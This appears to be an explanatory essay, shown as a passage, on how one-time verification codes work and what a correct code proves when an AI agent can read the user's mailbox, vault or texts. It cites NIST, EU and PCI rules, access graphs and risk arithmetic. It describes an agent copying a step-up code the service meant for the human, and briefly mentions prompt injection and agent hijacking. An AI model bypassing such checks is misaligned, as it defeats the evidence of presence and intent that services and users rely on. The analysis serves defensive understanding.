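# One-time codes sent to channels an AI agent can read

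## How one-time codes work and where agents meet them

A one-time code is a short number or string that an online service accepts once, or for a short time, as evidence about who is asking. Most people know it as the six digits that arrive by text message after they type a password. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to change the delivery address on a shop account. The agent opens the shop's site in the user's browser, where the user is already logged in, and fills in the new address. The shop then emails the user a six-digit code and asks for it on the page. The agent has the user's mailbox open in another tab, so it copies the code from the newest message and submits it. The shop changes the address without the user seeing the code.

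The user wanted the change, the code went to the right mailbox, and nobody broke into anything. But the shop sent the code to get evidence from outside the browser session, and the same program ran the session and supplied the code. Whether the check still served its purpose depends on how such codes work and whom they were meant to stop.

An AI agent here is a language model that uses tools to act inside a user's browser, mailbox, computer or accounts. A factor is one kind of evidence of identity: something the user knows (a password), has (a phone) or is (a fingerprint). The delivery channel is the inbox, phone number, app or vault in which the code appears. The shop used a step-up check, an extra proof that a service demands during a login or session before it allows a sensitive action. Services tend to save these checks for logins and changes that look risky, because the checks lock out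 real customers. Google's *New research* (2019) describes an experiment in which 38% of users did not have access to their phone when Google challenged them.

OpenAI's help page *Why Am I Being Asked to Verify My Login?* describes a typical step-up check. OpenAI may ask for extra proof when someone logs in from a new device or an unusual place, or updates sensitive account information. One form of proof is a six-digit code, sent to the registered email address, that the person types into the login screen. The stated aim is that "only you—or someone you authorize" can get into the account, wording broad enough to cover a delegate.

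### Codes that the service sends

To send a code by SMS or email, the service picks a random number, stores a copy with the pending request and sends the number over the chosen channel. When the browser submits digits, the service compares them with its copy. If they match, the service allows the request and the code can't be used again. If no digits arrive in time, the code expires.

The usual standard for one-time codes is NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology writes for federal agencies. Private companies don't have to follow it. The guidelines require each code to have at least six random digits, be used within ten minutes and work only once. They also require a limit on consecutive wrong guesses. Requesting a new code must not reset the count of failures, or an attacker could keep requesting codes and guessing indefinitely.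 *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, a chapter of the same guidelines, sets the limit at 100 consecutive failures. A hundred guesses at a six-digit code have a one in ten thousand chance of succeeding.

Practice has been less strict. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019), a study of Google logins, noted that SMS codes may stay valid for hours or even days.

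Codes sent by SMS and email can be intercepted in different ways. A text goes to whichever SIM card currently holds the phone number, so someone who persuades the phone company to move the number receives the codes. NIST currently classes codes sent over the telephone network as "restricted" and advises services to check for a recent SIM change or number transfer before sending one. It forbids using email as an out-of-band channel, meaning a channel separate from the one on which the person is logging in. This is because a password alone may open a mailbox, intermediate servers can intercept the mail, and an attacker who tampers with internet address records can reroute it. The ban exempts codes that only confirm an email address and codes for account recovery, which means regaining an account without the usual credentials.

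Many services email codes anyway. OpenAI users who turn on multifactor authentication (a login that needs two or more factors) can use authenticator apps, SMS or WhatsApp. Email isn't a standard option there, but OpenAI's step-up check still sends codes by email.

### Codes that an app computes

An authenticator app computes a time-based one-time password (TOTP) from a stored secret key and the current time. When the user sets up the app for an account, the service creates the key and passes it to the app, usually as a QR code on the screen. Because the app and the service then have the same key and can each check the time, they compute the same code without exchanging messages.

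M'Raihi, Machani and colleagues (2011), in *TOTP*, published the method as RFC 6238, a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force. It adapts an earlier scheme, driven by a counter in place of a clock, from M'Raihi, Bellare and colleagues (2005), in *HOTP*. The calculation is short:

```
T    = floor((current time − T0) / X)
code = Truncate(HMAC-SHA-1(K, T)) mod 10^d
```

The current time is Unix time, the number of seconds since midnight UTC on 1 January 1970. T0 is the starting point, normally zero, and X is the time step, normally 30 seconds, so T goes up by one every half minute. K is the secret key. HMAC-SHA-1, a keyed hash function, takes K and T and returns 20 bytes that look random to anyone without K. Truncate reduces those bytes to one number, and the last operation keeps its final d digits.

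RFC 6238 includes test values with which programmers can check their software. In one of them the key is the text string 12345678901234567890 and the clock stands at 59 seconds. Dividing 59 by 30 and rounding down gives T = 1. The hash function then returns these 20 bytes, here in hexadecimal, as *HOTP* lists them for the same key and a count of 1:

```
75 a4 8a 19 d4 cb e1 00 64 4e 8a c1 39 7e ea 74 7a 2d 33 ab
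```

Truncation starts with the last byte of the string, ab. Its lower half, b, is 11 in decimal, so the method reads four bytes starting at position 11, counting from zero. These are c1 39 7e ea. The method then clears the topmost bit, which changes c1 to 41, because some processors would otherwise read the number as negative. The result, 41397eea, is 1,094,287,082 in decimal. The test uses eight-digit codes, so the code is the remainder after division by 100,000,000. This is 94287082, which matches the published value. An app that displays six digits would show 287082. One second later, T becomes 2 and the same app would show 359152.

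To check a code, the service runs the same calculation and compares the results. People type slowly and clocks drift, so it normally accepts slightly old codes too. M'Raihi and colleagues recommend allowing at most one extra time step for network delay. In their example of clock drift, a service that accepts codes from up to two steps back tolerates a gap of about 89 seconds. Once the service has accepted a code, it must refuse that code if it is sent again.

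*HOTP* also estimates an attacker's chance of guessing a code as roughly s × v / 10^d, where s is the number of codes the service would accept at that moment, v is the number of attempts, and d is the number of digits. With six digits, two acceptable codes and NIST's ceiling of 100 attempts, the chance is one in 5,000. M'Raihi and colleagues recommend setting the limit on attempts as low as possible without making the service hard to use, or making the service wait longer after each failure, for example five seconds, then ten, and so on.

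According to the analysis in *HOTP*, an attacker who has collected many old codes does no better than chance at predicting the next one. But anyone who copies the key, K, can compute every future code that the user's app will produce. NIST lets users export the key and keep it in a synchronised store that meets its requirements, so the key may be stored in places other than a phone.

### The attacker the codes were meant to stop

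One-time codes are meant to stop a remote attacker who has the password and nothing else. Passwords leak in bulk when intruders copy a site's database, people reuse them across sites, and a stolen one works from anywhere until its owner changes it. M'Raihi and colleagues argued in 2005 that the growth of network threats had exposed the weakness of static passwords. If the service also requires a code that appears only on the user's phone or in the user's inbox, an attacker with only the password can't log in.

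Doerfler and colleagues, a team from New York University and Google, measured how often that works. They matched records of stolen credentials and known attacks against Google logins from February to May 2018 to see what happened when Google's risk system answered a suspicious login with a challenge. Their data cover 300,000 challenges to automated bots, which try passwords from breaches or guess them, and 50,867 challenges to phishers, who collect passwords through fake login pages. Another 453 challenges come from targeted attacks on 214 accounts. The figures below show the share of challenges that the attacker did not pass. They include the phone prompt, where the user taps "Yes" on a device, for comparison.

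| Challenge | Bots | Phishers | Targeted attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMS code | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Authenticator-app code | 100% | 94% | too few cases |
| Code to a backup email address | 100% | 92% | too few cases |
| Prompt on the user's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |

The gap between SMS and the authenticator app among phishers means little, since the app's figure has a margin of error of seven points.

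According to the study, the bots failed every time because they had no real-time access to the codes and no access to the victims' other accounts. Phishers did somewhat better, probably by relaying codes. The fake page asks the victim for the code as well as the password, and the attacker enters the code on the real site before it expires. Phishers did best against backup email, where they passed 8% of challenges, and Doerfler and colleagues take this higher rate as a sign that some of them could already open the backup mailbox. The targeted attackers had more time to spend on each victim. Google describes "hack for hire" groups that charge around $750 to break into a single account and may keep trying for more than a month, and estimates that one user in a million faces this level of risk.

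The 100% figure may overstate the protection against bots. Some bots may only have wanted to learn whether a password was valid and never tried to solve the challenge, and the study warns that its results probably underestimate what bots could do. The study counts attackers who gave up as stopped, along with those who entered a wrong code. The sample also includes only attackers Google could identify. The logins are from 2018, so the table is best treated as historical.

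*How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Romero and colleagues, 2023) later found a similar result for accounts with suspicious activity in Microsoft's Azure Active Directory, a system that organisations use to manage logins. It estimates that multifactor authentication cut the risk of compromise by 99.22% overall, and by 98.56% for accounts whose credentials had leaked. The second figure is closest to the case of a thief who has the password, and it means his chance of getting in falls to about one seventieth of what it was. Both percentages are for multifactor authentication as a whole, so they don't measure the effect of texted codes alone.

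These are strong results. They are also results about intruders, people whom the account's owner never let in.

### What an agent can hold

An agent can get one-time codes much more easily than a password thief can, because the user gives it access. In a logged-in browser, it can use sessions that services have already approved, including webmail. A connector, which lets an agent read or act in a service such as Gmail through its programming interface, can supply the messages without a browser. An agent that controls a desktop can read whatever the screen shows, which on some computers includes text messages copied from the phone. A credential vault, such as a password manager, holds passwords and often TOTP secrets, so an agent with access to one may find the password and the current code in the same entry.

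Any of these can give an agent what the 2018 bots lacked, either the code while it is still valid or access to the account that receives it. NIST allows two channels to end on the same device, provided the device does not leak information from one to the other without the participation of the person logging in. An agent that copies a code from a mail tab to a shop tab while its user is away from the screen seems to violate that condition.

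A user would also want the agent to handle the code because an agent with the mailbox open gets through in seconds, while many people give up. Doerfler and colleagues ran an experiment that showed challenges to real account holders on familiar devices and let them skip. Only 22% passed the challenge that sent a code to a backup email address, and 56% gave up on it.

The inbox that receives the shop's codes also receives mail from anyone who knows the address. This exposes the agent to prompt injection, in which someone places text in a page or message and the agent mistakes it for instructions.

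## What a correct code tells the service

When the shop receives the right six digits, it learns that they match the ones it sent. It then changes the delivery address, as if the customer had asked for the change in person. Getting from the matching digits to the customer's wish takes five steps:

1. Reading: someone could read the delivery channel before the code expired.
2. Control: that someone controls the channel and didn't just glimpse one message.
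3. Identity: whoever controls the channel is the account holder.
4. Presence: the account holder is there now, taking part in the session.
5. Intent: the account holder wants this particular action.

A correct code is strong evidence only that the code was read. Guessing six random digits rarely works, so a match almost always means that the digits got from the channel to the page. They may have passed through several people or programs, and a code relayed by a phisher produces the same match.

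A correct code is weaker evidence of control. NIST defines possession and control of an authenticator (here, the thing that produces or receives the code) as the ability to activate and use it, and in its glossary accepts the ability to produce valid codes "on demand" as proof. One correct code shows only that a code was read once. A visitor can read a code displayed on someone else's locked phone without being able to unlock the phone. NIST advises against displaying codes on a locked device, though the device should still indicate that one has arrived.

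A service treats a correct code as proof of identity because the customer earlier registered a phone number, an email address or an app, and the service assumes that nobody else uses it. The code does not depend on whether the customer is present when the request is made or intends to make it. NIST's definition of authentication covers only identity: a person proves possession and control of an authenticator "to demonstrate that they are the subscriber". A shop that changes an address because it received a correct code is also assuming that the customer is present and wants the change.

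### What the account holder possesses

Security people usually class a code as evidence of something the user has, but that thing is different for SMS, email and an authenticator app.

A correct code sent by SMS shows control of a phone number. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU regulator, had to be precise about what the user possesses because EU payment law defines possession as "something only the user possesses". According to the EBA's *Qualification of SMS OTP as an authentication factor*, this is typically the SIM card associated with the number, not the text message itself. The bank must also take measures against copying. A SIM card suits this role fairly well because a thief who moves the number to another card cuts off the owner's phone, which gives the owner a chance to notice.

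Text messages are easier to copy than the SIM card. Apple's *Automatically fill in SMS passcodes on iPhone*, a help page for an older version of the system, notes that texts received on an iPhone can also appear on the owner's other Apple devices, including a Mac. Some numbers don't depend on a SIM card. NIST's *Change Log* records that the current guidelines dropped an earlier ban on sending codes to internet phone (VoIP) numbers. A person who receives texts through an internet phone service may need only a login to read them, in which case what they possess is an account.

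A correct emailed code shows that whoever entered it had access to an email account. Several people and programs can have the same mailbox open at once, and the owner loses nothing that would reveal this. One bank asked the EBA to accept emailed codes, arguing that they combine two factors, the code and the mailbox password. The EBA's reply, *Strong Authentication*, instead considers how the mailbox is tied to a device. An emailed code can be evidence of possession only if the mail app or browser has a unique connection to a device and the mailbox is accessible solely through a registered device. Ordinary webmail fails that test because people can open it on any device. A mailbox that an agent reads from a company's servers also fails.

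With an authenticator app, the user has the secret key, and neither the user nor the service sees any sign if someone copies it. NIST requires the service to guard its own copy closely, and its examples of how attackers duplicate an authenticator include taking keys from synchronised stores. So a TOTP code is evidence that someone can use the key, but not that the key is on only one phone.

NIST's rules on out-of-band channels partly follow these differences. They describe an out-of-band authenticator as a physical device that the service can address individually over a channel separate from the login. A phone with a SIM card fits the description, while an email address identifies no device in particular. But NIST bans emailed codes because of what outsiders could do. The reason most relevant to possession is that a password alone may open the mailbox, in which case the emailed code is only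 indirect evidence of something the user knows.

NIST classes a method as "restricted" when it has become less secure but some public services still need it. Codes sent over the telephone network are currently the only methods in this category. An organisation that uses them must offer at least one unrestricted alternative, warn users of the risks, and plan for when NIST stops accepting them. NIST requires this because users share the risk and may have little understanding of it or control over it.

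OpenAI also doesn't offer email as a standard second factor, but it does use email for account recovery. According to OpenAI's *Managing multi-factor authentication (MFA)*, a user who has lost every configured method must first complete a verification process with support staff, which can take a few days. Support then provides an emailed login that works once, and the user can never use this route again. The staff establish who the person is before the email goes out, so OpenAI relies less on the email for that than it does when it sends a code as a step-up check at login.

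### Four ways to supply the same code

Suppose four services each send a code and receive the correct digits within a minute.

In the first case, the account holder is at the computer, and a spouse reads the code aloud from the phone in the kitchen. In the second, an assistant books flights through a director's airline account and takes the code from a mailbox they share. In the third, the account holder is shopping on a phone, which fills in the code from a text. In the fourth, a user asks an AI agent in the morning to update some accounts and goes into a meeting, and the agent fetches the code through a mail connector.

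| Step | Spouse | Assistant | Autofill | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | The spouse reads it | The assistant reads it | The phone's software reads it | The agent reads it |
| Control | The spouse has the phone for now | Director and assistant share it | The holder has the phone | User and agent share it |
| Is the reader the account holder? | No, but the person typing is | No | The software acts on the holder's own phone | No |
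| Is the holder present? | Yes | No, but another person is | Yes | No |
| Does the holder want this action? | Yes | Probably | Probably, but may not have read the text | Depends on whose instructions the agent follows, and how well |

When the code goes to the spouse's phone, the service correctly concludes that the account holder is present and wants the action, but only because it wrongly assumes that the account holder controls the phone. NIST tells services for the public not to stop several people from registering the same device, and gives the example of a family phone that receives codes. A code sent to that phone doesn't distinguish between members of the household, so the service has to rely on the password to tell them apart. If the spouse also knows the password, the service can't tell whether the spouse or the account holder is logging in.

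The assistant's case is further from what the service assumes, since the director may be on a plane. The service is wrong about who is there, though the director probably does want the flight. NIST concedes that authentication can do almost nothing when users collude with attackers. An assistant isn't an attacker, but the same limit applies, because anyone who can read a code can pass it on or let someone else read it. Whether the director's permission makes the check valid is a separate question.

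Phone software was reading codes for autofill long before agents did. Older iPhones displayed the code above the keyboard for the user to tap. Apple now says codes fill in automatically from iOS 17 on, with an option to delete them after use, and MacRumors reports that this option covers Mail as well as Messages. Someone still opened the page on that phone and is waiting to get in, so an autofilled code remains mostly good evidence that a person is present. But autofill makes the user less attentive to the message, which matters if the service also treats the code as evidence of intent.

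The agent's connector typically works with an access token, a credential that lets an application use a service on the user's behalf. NIST forbids a service to treat such a token, without other signals, as a sign that the user is present, since the token may stay valid long after the user has left. The mail provider can follow this rule because it receives the token, but the shop can't because it receives only six digits. If the shop treats a correct code as a sign that the user is present, it relies on the inference that the mail provider may not make, without knowing that a token was involved.

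### Intent to log in and intent to act

NIST's term "authentication intent" covers less than the last step in the chain, though the two sound alike. A login process demonstrates authentication intent if it requires the person to respond explicitly to each request. This requirement is meant to make it harder for malware on a computer to use an authenticator without the owner's knowledge. Pressing a button on a security key counts, but a face scan may not, because a phone's front camera can capture the owner's face while they are doing something else.

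NIST's glossary says that one-time passwords also establish authentication intent as part of their operation, and the main text gives the example of a person entering an authenticator's output. This holds only if a person enters the code. When an agent copies it instead, the process still completes, but the user hasn't responded to the request. The user may have expressed intent only in general terms, hours earlier, by giving the agent a task.

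NIST requires authentication intent only at the highest of its three assurance levels for logins. It recommends intent at the middle level and makes it optional at the lowest. Codes don't qualify for the highest level, because logins there must use a cryptographic key that can't leave its hardware. A service that relies on codes can therefore meet the guidelines without demonstrating intent.

Even a person who types the code has shown only that they want to log in, or to get past whatever the page is asking for. NIST points out that typing a code by hand doesn't bind it to a particular session, which is why relaying works. The victim is present and wants to log in, but the phisher uses the code to complete a different login.

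Some banks try to get evidence that the customer intended a particular action. Schneier on Security's *Perverse Vulnerability from Interaction between 2-Factor Authentication and iOS AutoFill* reports the researcher Andreas Gutmann's distinction between user authentication, which is about who someone is, and transaction authentication, which attests that the action is the one the person intended. For transaction authentication, the bank usually texts the code with the details of the payment request it has received. Entering the code is then evidence of intent, if the customer has read the details.

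The 2018 article *When Convenience Creates Risk*, on the security blog Bentham's Gaze, shows what can happen when a customer doesn't check the transaction details sent with a code. In one simulated attack, malware in the browser secretly changes the destination of a bank transfer. The text message gives the destination the bank received, so anyone who read it would catch the fraud. But the phone extracts the code and Apple's autofill offers it on the page, so a customer can approve the payment to the attacker without reading the message. In another attack, a customer paying a shop £22 approves the attacker's own £20 purchase because the altered page presents the difference as a discount.

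Apple had already added the payment amount to the suggestion in response to an earlier warning. Bentham's Gaze objected that the suggestion still left out the sender and the purpose of the code, and that an attacker can change the destination without changing the amount. The demonstrations concern iOS 12 and don't measure how often such fraud happened. But they show that a check on intent can fail without any software bug, even when the account holder is present, holding the right phone, and entering the right code.

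An AI agent is in some ways better placed than a hurried customer to check the bank's message, because it can read the whole text and compare the destination with the one its user gave it every time. But the same agent also filled in the transfer. If it misunderstood the instruction and chose the wrong supplier, the message will name the supplier it expects, and it won't notice the mistake. The bank sent the details so that someone other than the software in the session would check them.

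### Whether codes ever proved presence

A sceptic could reply that agents haven't reduced what a correct code proves. Codes never proved presence, and NIST doesn't define authentication as proof of presence. Spouses and assistants already supplied codes, and so did malware. NIST's list of threats includes a malicious app that reads codes from text messages.

As long as people did nearly all the reading, a correct code was useful evidence, though not proof, that someone had looked at the phone or inbox within the last few minutes, because codes expire quickly. That person was usually the account holder, since most people keep their phones and mailboxes to themselves. The NIST guidelines use the code as indirect evidence of presence. NIST no longer accepts a method in which the user compares two numbers and taps to approve, because people approved requests without comparing anything. It requires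 the user to transfer the secret from one channel to the other, to increase assurance that the person is "actively participating in the session". It also has services repeat authentication periodically to confirm that the user hasn't walked away.

The strength of such evidence depends on how much likelier a correct code is when the holder is present than when the holder is absent:

```
odds of presence after the code
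  = odds before × P(correct code | present) / P(correct code | absent)
```

Suppose, hypothetically, that an account holder who is present enters the code correctly 90% of the time, and that when the holder is absent, a correct code still arrives 1% of the time, through an assistant, a relative or a thief. A correct code then multiplies the odds that the holder is present by 90. But if an agent can read the mailbox and enters the code correctly 90% of the time whether or not the holder is present, the two rates are equal, so a correct code doesn't change the odds.

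The service usually doesn't know which accounts have such an agent. If one account in ten has one, the chance of a correct code in the holder's absence rises from 1% to 9.9%, and the ratio falls from 90 to about 9. The lower ratio applies to every customer, including those who have never used an agent, because the service has to interpret all their codes the same way.

An AI agent can both start a request and read the code, so the whole exchange can take place without anyone looking at it. Human assistants already start requests while the account holder is away, and phones already read codes by software. But a human assistant sees the message, and autofill works for a person who has opened the page. With an agent, the service can no longer assume from a correct code that a person was present, or infer intent from that person's attention.

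A correct code is as strong evidence that the message was read as it was before the agent had access to the mailbox. The code is no easier to guess and expires just as quickly. The mailbox still belongs to the account holder, who can disconnect the agent, and a thief who has only the account password still can't get the code from the mailbox.

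## When two factors are independent

Two factors are independent if obtaining one does not help anyone obtain the other. Without independence, a second factor adds little security. For example, if a user writes a password and a PIN on the same sticky note, anyone who finds the note has both.

An agent with the shop open in one tab and the email account in another has both factors. It doesn't need to know the shop password, because the session is already logged in. Whether the two factors are still independent depends on how independence is defined and on who is trying to get in.

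### What the rules require

EU payment law requires authentication factors to be independent. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017) sets the technical rules for "strong customer authentication". Banks and other payment providers must apply it, with some exemptions, when a customer accesses a payment account online, makes an electronic payment or takes any other remote action that carries a risk of fraud. The customer must supply at least two factors, which the regulation calls "elements". Article 9 requires the provider to ensure that a breach of one element "does not compromise the reliability of the other elements". The UK's financial regulator, the FCA, has the same wording in *Article 9 Independence of the elements*.

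Phones make this difficult. A customer who orders a payment in a banking app and approves it on the same phone has put both elements where one piece of malware might reach them. The regulation calls such a phone a multi-purpose device and allows it on three conditions:

1. The software on the device must use separated secure execution environments, which keep one program's secrets away from the others.
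2. The provider must have a way to check that neither the customer nor anyone else has altered the software or the device.
3. If someone has altered it, the provider must have a way to limit the consequences.

These conditions fit malware better than an agent. Malware typically tampers with a device or tries to read another program's memory. An agent the user installed may not need to do either, because it can read a code off the screen after the secure environment displays it. An agent that reads mail through a connector may run on a company's servers, so a check of the customer's phone would find nothing wrong. A bank could meet all three conditions while a single agent handled both elements.

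Article 9's general rule isn't limited to devices, but it concerns the elements' "technology, algorithms and parameters", so it seems to govern how providers build them. It doesn't obviously cover a customer who gives both elements to the same helper. Other articles require providers to guard against disclosure to "unauthorised parties", and whether an agent is one depends on whether it has permission.

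The EU is slowly replacing these rules. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) gives an indicative date of 14 December 2026 for the European Parliament's vote on a new Payment Services Regulation, and most of the package would not apply until late 2028 or 2029. According to IDnow, which sells identity checks, the new regulation will let providers use two biometric elements, such as face and voice recognition, and the EBA will have to define what independence means in practice. If so, the definition will matter more than it does now, because one phone can capture a face and a voice at the same moment.

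The card industry's definition is easier to apply. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Multi-Factor Authentication* (2017), guidance for organisations that handle payment cards, defines factors as independent when access to one does not grant access to another and the compromise of one does not affect the integrity or confidentiality of another. It gives the example of an emailed code, which is not an independent factor if the same username and password open both the service and the mailbox that receives the code.

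The guidance also assesses several ways an employee might connect to a company network. In one, the employee logs in to a laptop, which also unlocks a program that generates codes. The browser then fills in the network password, for instance from a password manager. The network receives two different kinds of factor, a password and a code, but under the guidance they are not independent because the laptop login gave access to both.

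The guidance accepts a similar arrangement in which the code comes from a separate phone, even if the laptop and the network share a password. If the employee also connects to the network from that phone, the company needs further controls.

Preventing anyone from copying the code generator off the laptop doesn't fully solve the problem. If everyone who can log in to the laptop, in person or remotely, can use the generator, the guidance counts the login as "something you know" twice. An agent that operates a desktop remotely is in much the same position, because it can use whatever the computer holds without physically having it.

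The laptop cases matter here because Article 9, read literally, is about one breach leading to another, as when a thief finds that a stolen password also opens the mailbox. Someone who takes over an agent gets the password and the mailbox at once, so neither breach has to lead to the other. The PCI definition is worded similarly, but its examples make clear that the factors are not independent if one thing gives access to both.

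The PCI Security Standards Council's 2017 guidance was optional, but the Council came close to making its definition of independence binding in 2018, when it answered a question about two-step logins, such as ones that ask for a code only after accepting the password. These logins did not strictly count as multi-factor under the guidance, because an attacker who sees the code page learns that the password was right. The Council said they might still satisfy its mandatory standard if the two methods were independent, and it repeated the 2017 definition.

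In August 2025, the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI SSC Releases New Guidance on Authentication and Cryptography* announced a replacement for the 2017 text that is broader and also optional. The council's answer about two-step logins, *Is two-step authentication acceptable for PCI DSS Requirement 8.4?* (2026), now only refers readers to the new document. The 2017 text gives a clear definition, but it is no longer current advice.

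### Independent against whom

Whether two factors are independent depends on the attacker, though neither definition includes one. For example, the shop asks for a password and then emails a code.

| Who is trying to get in | What they start with | Does it give them the rest? |
|---|---|---|
| A phisher who has collected only the password | The shop password | No |
| A phisher who relays codes | A victim typing into a fake page | Yes, while the victim keeps typing |
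| Someone who has broken into the mailbox | The mailbox | Often, through an emailed password reset |
| Someone who controls the agent | The shop session and the mailbox | They start with both |

The shop does the same thing in all four cases. Its password and code are independent against the phisher who has only the password, but not against the person who controls the agent. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) defines independence for agents this way, relative to what the agent can reach.

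The safer method depends on what the agent can open. Suppose a user's agent can read email but not texts. Someone who takes over the agent can then read an emailed code but not a texted one, so only the texted code is independent of the shop session. An authenticator app on the phone would be as safe as the texted code, unless the user has saved the app's secret key in a vault that the agent can open.

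To tell whether two factors are independent, a service would need to know what the agent can read. Counting the factors or checking that they are of different kinds isn't enough.

### What a shared agent does to the odds

The next figures are invented and serve only to show how the risks combine. Suppose that in any one year a customer has a 5% chance of losing the shop password to a thief and a 2% chance of losing control of the mailbox. If the two losses are independent, the chance of both is their product:

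```
P(both) = 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, or 0.1%
```

Now the customer gives an agent access to both the shop and the mailbox, and there is a 1% chance in the year that an outsider hijacks the agent and uses that access. The outsider no longer needs to steal the password or break into the mailbox. Assume too that a hijacking has nothing to do with the other two thefts. Then:

```
P(both) = 0.001 + 0.01 − (0.001 × 0.01) = 0.01099, or about 1.1%
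```

The subtraction avoids double-counting the rare year in which the outsider could have got in either way. The risk is about eleven times what it was, even though the password and mailbox are each as well protected as before.

Almost all of the 1.1% comes from the hijacking, so protecting the password no longer helps much. If the customer halves the chance of password theft, the total falls only to 1.05%. Adding a third factor that a thief has a 2% chance of stealing would cut the risk from separate thefts to 0.002%, but if the agent can read that factor too, the total stays at about 1%.

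The result also depends heavily on the invented 1%. If the chance of hijacking were 0.1%, the total would be about 0.2%, double the original risk instead of eleven times it. If the chance were 0.01%, the agent would increase the original risk by only a tenth.

The table compares the agent with other arrangements, using the same invented figures.

| Arrangement | Chance that an outsider gets both in a year | Compared with full independence |
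|---|---|---|
| No agent, independent factors | 0.10% | 1 |
| Agent can read the mailbox but has no access to the shop | 0.15% | 1.5 times |
| No agent, but one customer in five uses the shop password for the mailbox too | 1.08% | 10.8 times |
| Agent has access to both | 1.10% | 11 times |

The third row is an average over all customers. The fifth who reuse the password have a 5% chance of losing both factors, because losing the password is enough to lose both, while the others stay at 0.1%. On these figures, password reuse does about as much damage as the agent. PCI guidance used the same case as its example in 2017.

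In the second row, an outsider who hijacks an agent with access only to the mailbox must still steal the password, unless the mailbox can be used to reset it. Many services let anyone who can read the mail do this by clicking "forgot password" and waiting for the link.

### Following access from one account to the next

Finding such routes requires looking at all of a user's accounts together, because people often get into one account through another, for example through a recovery email, a password manager or single sign-on (where one account logs the user in to other services). *User Account Access Graphs* (Hammann, Radomirović and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method for this. An access graph shows which credentials, devices and accounts give access to which other accounts. It can also include a physical letterbox, if a bank sends credentials by post.

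*Tactics for Account Access Graphs* (Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between things needed together to get into an account, such as a password and a code, and alternative routes in, such as normal login and account recovery. An attacker needs everything on one route but can choose the easiest route, so a strong login doesn't help much if account recovery is weak.

Here is an access graph in words for a hypothetical user with a mailbox, phone, vault, shop account and bank account. A plus sign means the route needs both things.

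```
phone    opens with   handset + passcode

mailbox  opens with   phone                        (mail app stays logged in)
         or with      mailbox password

vault    opens with   master password + phone      (normal login)
         or with      mailbox                      (emailed recovery link)

shop     opens with   shop password + mailbox      (normal login, emailed code)
         or with      mailbox                      (emailed reset link, then code)

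bank     opens with   bank password + phone        (texted code)
         or with      bank password + TOTP secret  (authenticator code)
```

The vault contains the passwords for the mailbox, the shop and the bank. It also contains the bank's TOTP secret, because the user found it convenient to keep the codes next to the passwords. The user has memorised only the master password and the phone's passcode.

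If someone has only the open mailbox, we can find everything they can reach by going through the routes, adding whatever has become available, and repeating until a pass adds nothing.

1. The starting set is the mailbox.
2. The shop will send a reset link and then a code to the mailbox, so the shop joins the set. The maker of the vault will send a recovery link there, so the vault joins too. The bank stays closed because this person doesn't have the bank password yet.
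3. The vault supplies the bank password and the TOTP secret. With the secret, this person can compute the current code, so the bank joins the set.
4. Only the phone remains, and it needs the handset and its passcode. Nothing in the set supplies these, so the search stops.

Anyone who can read the mailbox can get into the shop, vault and bank accounts. The bank never sends codes by email, and its login requires both a password and an authenticator code. But these factors are not independent, because the user keeps both in a vault that anyone with access to the mailbox can recover.

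If the user gives the agent only the shop password, perhaps so that it can place an order, and withholds access to the mailbox, the agent can't use the shop's normal login because that needs the emailed code. It can't use the reset either, and the shop password doesn't help it get into the vault, the bank or the phone. The search stops in the first pass with no account open. Someone who hijacks this agent gains no more than someone who steals the password.

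The result is very different if the user disconnects the mailbox but leaves the vault unlocked for the agent. The vault holds the mailbox password, so in the first pass the agent regains access to the mailbox and reaches the bank. It then reaches the shop. This gives it as much access as an agent with the open mailbox had, which a user who looked only at the list of connected services could easily miss.

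Small changes to the graph also make a large difference. If the vault's maker did not accept an emailed link as proof of identity, the open mailbox would give access only to the shop. If the user kept the TOTP secret only on the phone, the mailbox would still give access to the vault and the bank password, but both routes into the bank would need the phone.

The same graph shows why people keep weak recovery routes. Suppose the user loses the phone and has no open sessions elsewhere. Opening the vault requires both the master password and the phone, and the vault's recovery link goes to a mailbox whose password is in the vault, so the user is locked out of every account. *User Account Access Graphs* looks for lockout risks as well as security weaknesses, and the phone in this setup is both, because a thief who has it unlocked can open every account.

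### What the graph changes in the arithmetic

The shop in this example corrects the earlier calculation. Its customer seemed to face a 0.1% risk, on the assumption that a thief needed both the password and the mailbox. But the mailbox alone is enough to get into the shop, so the risk without an agent is at least the 2% chance of losing the mailbox. If the agent adds a 1% chance of hijacking, the total becomes:

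```
P(shop) = 1 − (0.98 × 0.99) = 0.0298, or about 3%
```

For a customer with an emailed reset, whose factors were already less independent, the agent raises the risk by about half. The risk rises elevenfold only for a customer whose factors were independent beforehand. An extra percentage point of risk is equally bad for both customers.

The graph also gives a more exact test of independence. Write reach(S) for everything that someone who starts with the set S can get. Two factors, a and b, are independent for this person if neither leads to the other:

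```
b is not in reach(S + a)   and   a is not in reach(S + b)
```

For a stranger, S is empty. In the example, a thief with the shop password can't use it to get into the mailbox, but a thief with the mailbox can get the shop password through the vault and then has both factors. PCI's definition requires independence in both directions, so the shop's two factors didn't meet it even before an agent was involved.

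Someone who controls the agent starts with everything the agent can use. If that includes the mailbox, they can also get the bank password and the bank's TOTP secret, so for them neither factor is independent of the other. The two factors are independent for a stranger who starts with only one of them and can't use it to get the other.

This test treats access as all or nothing, but in practice a recovery request may trigger a warning or take days. Access also changes as people use it, and Arnaboldi and colleagues extend the graphs to track how users and adversaries add and remove credentials over time. The order of events matters because disconnecting an agent doesn't erase what it has already copied. If a hijacked agent has read the bank's TOTP secret, the outsider can keep computing valid codes after the user removes the agent, until the user replaces the secret.

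Few people could list from memory how their accounts connect. In *I'm Surprised So Much Is Connected*, Hammann, Crabb and colleagues (2022) analysed the account setups of 20 participants. They note that an email account is especially critical when it is used for recovery or single sign-on, and that generic advice doesn't fix problems specific to one person's connections. Usability and privacy concerns had kept participants from improving their security. A sample of 20 is too small to show how common any particular weakness is, but the study gives some reason to doubt that users who connect an agent to their email know what else they have connected it to.

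### What synchronised phones did first

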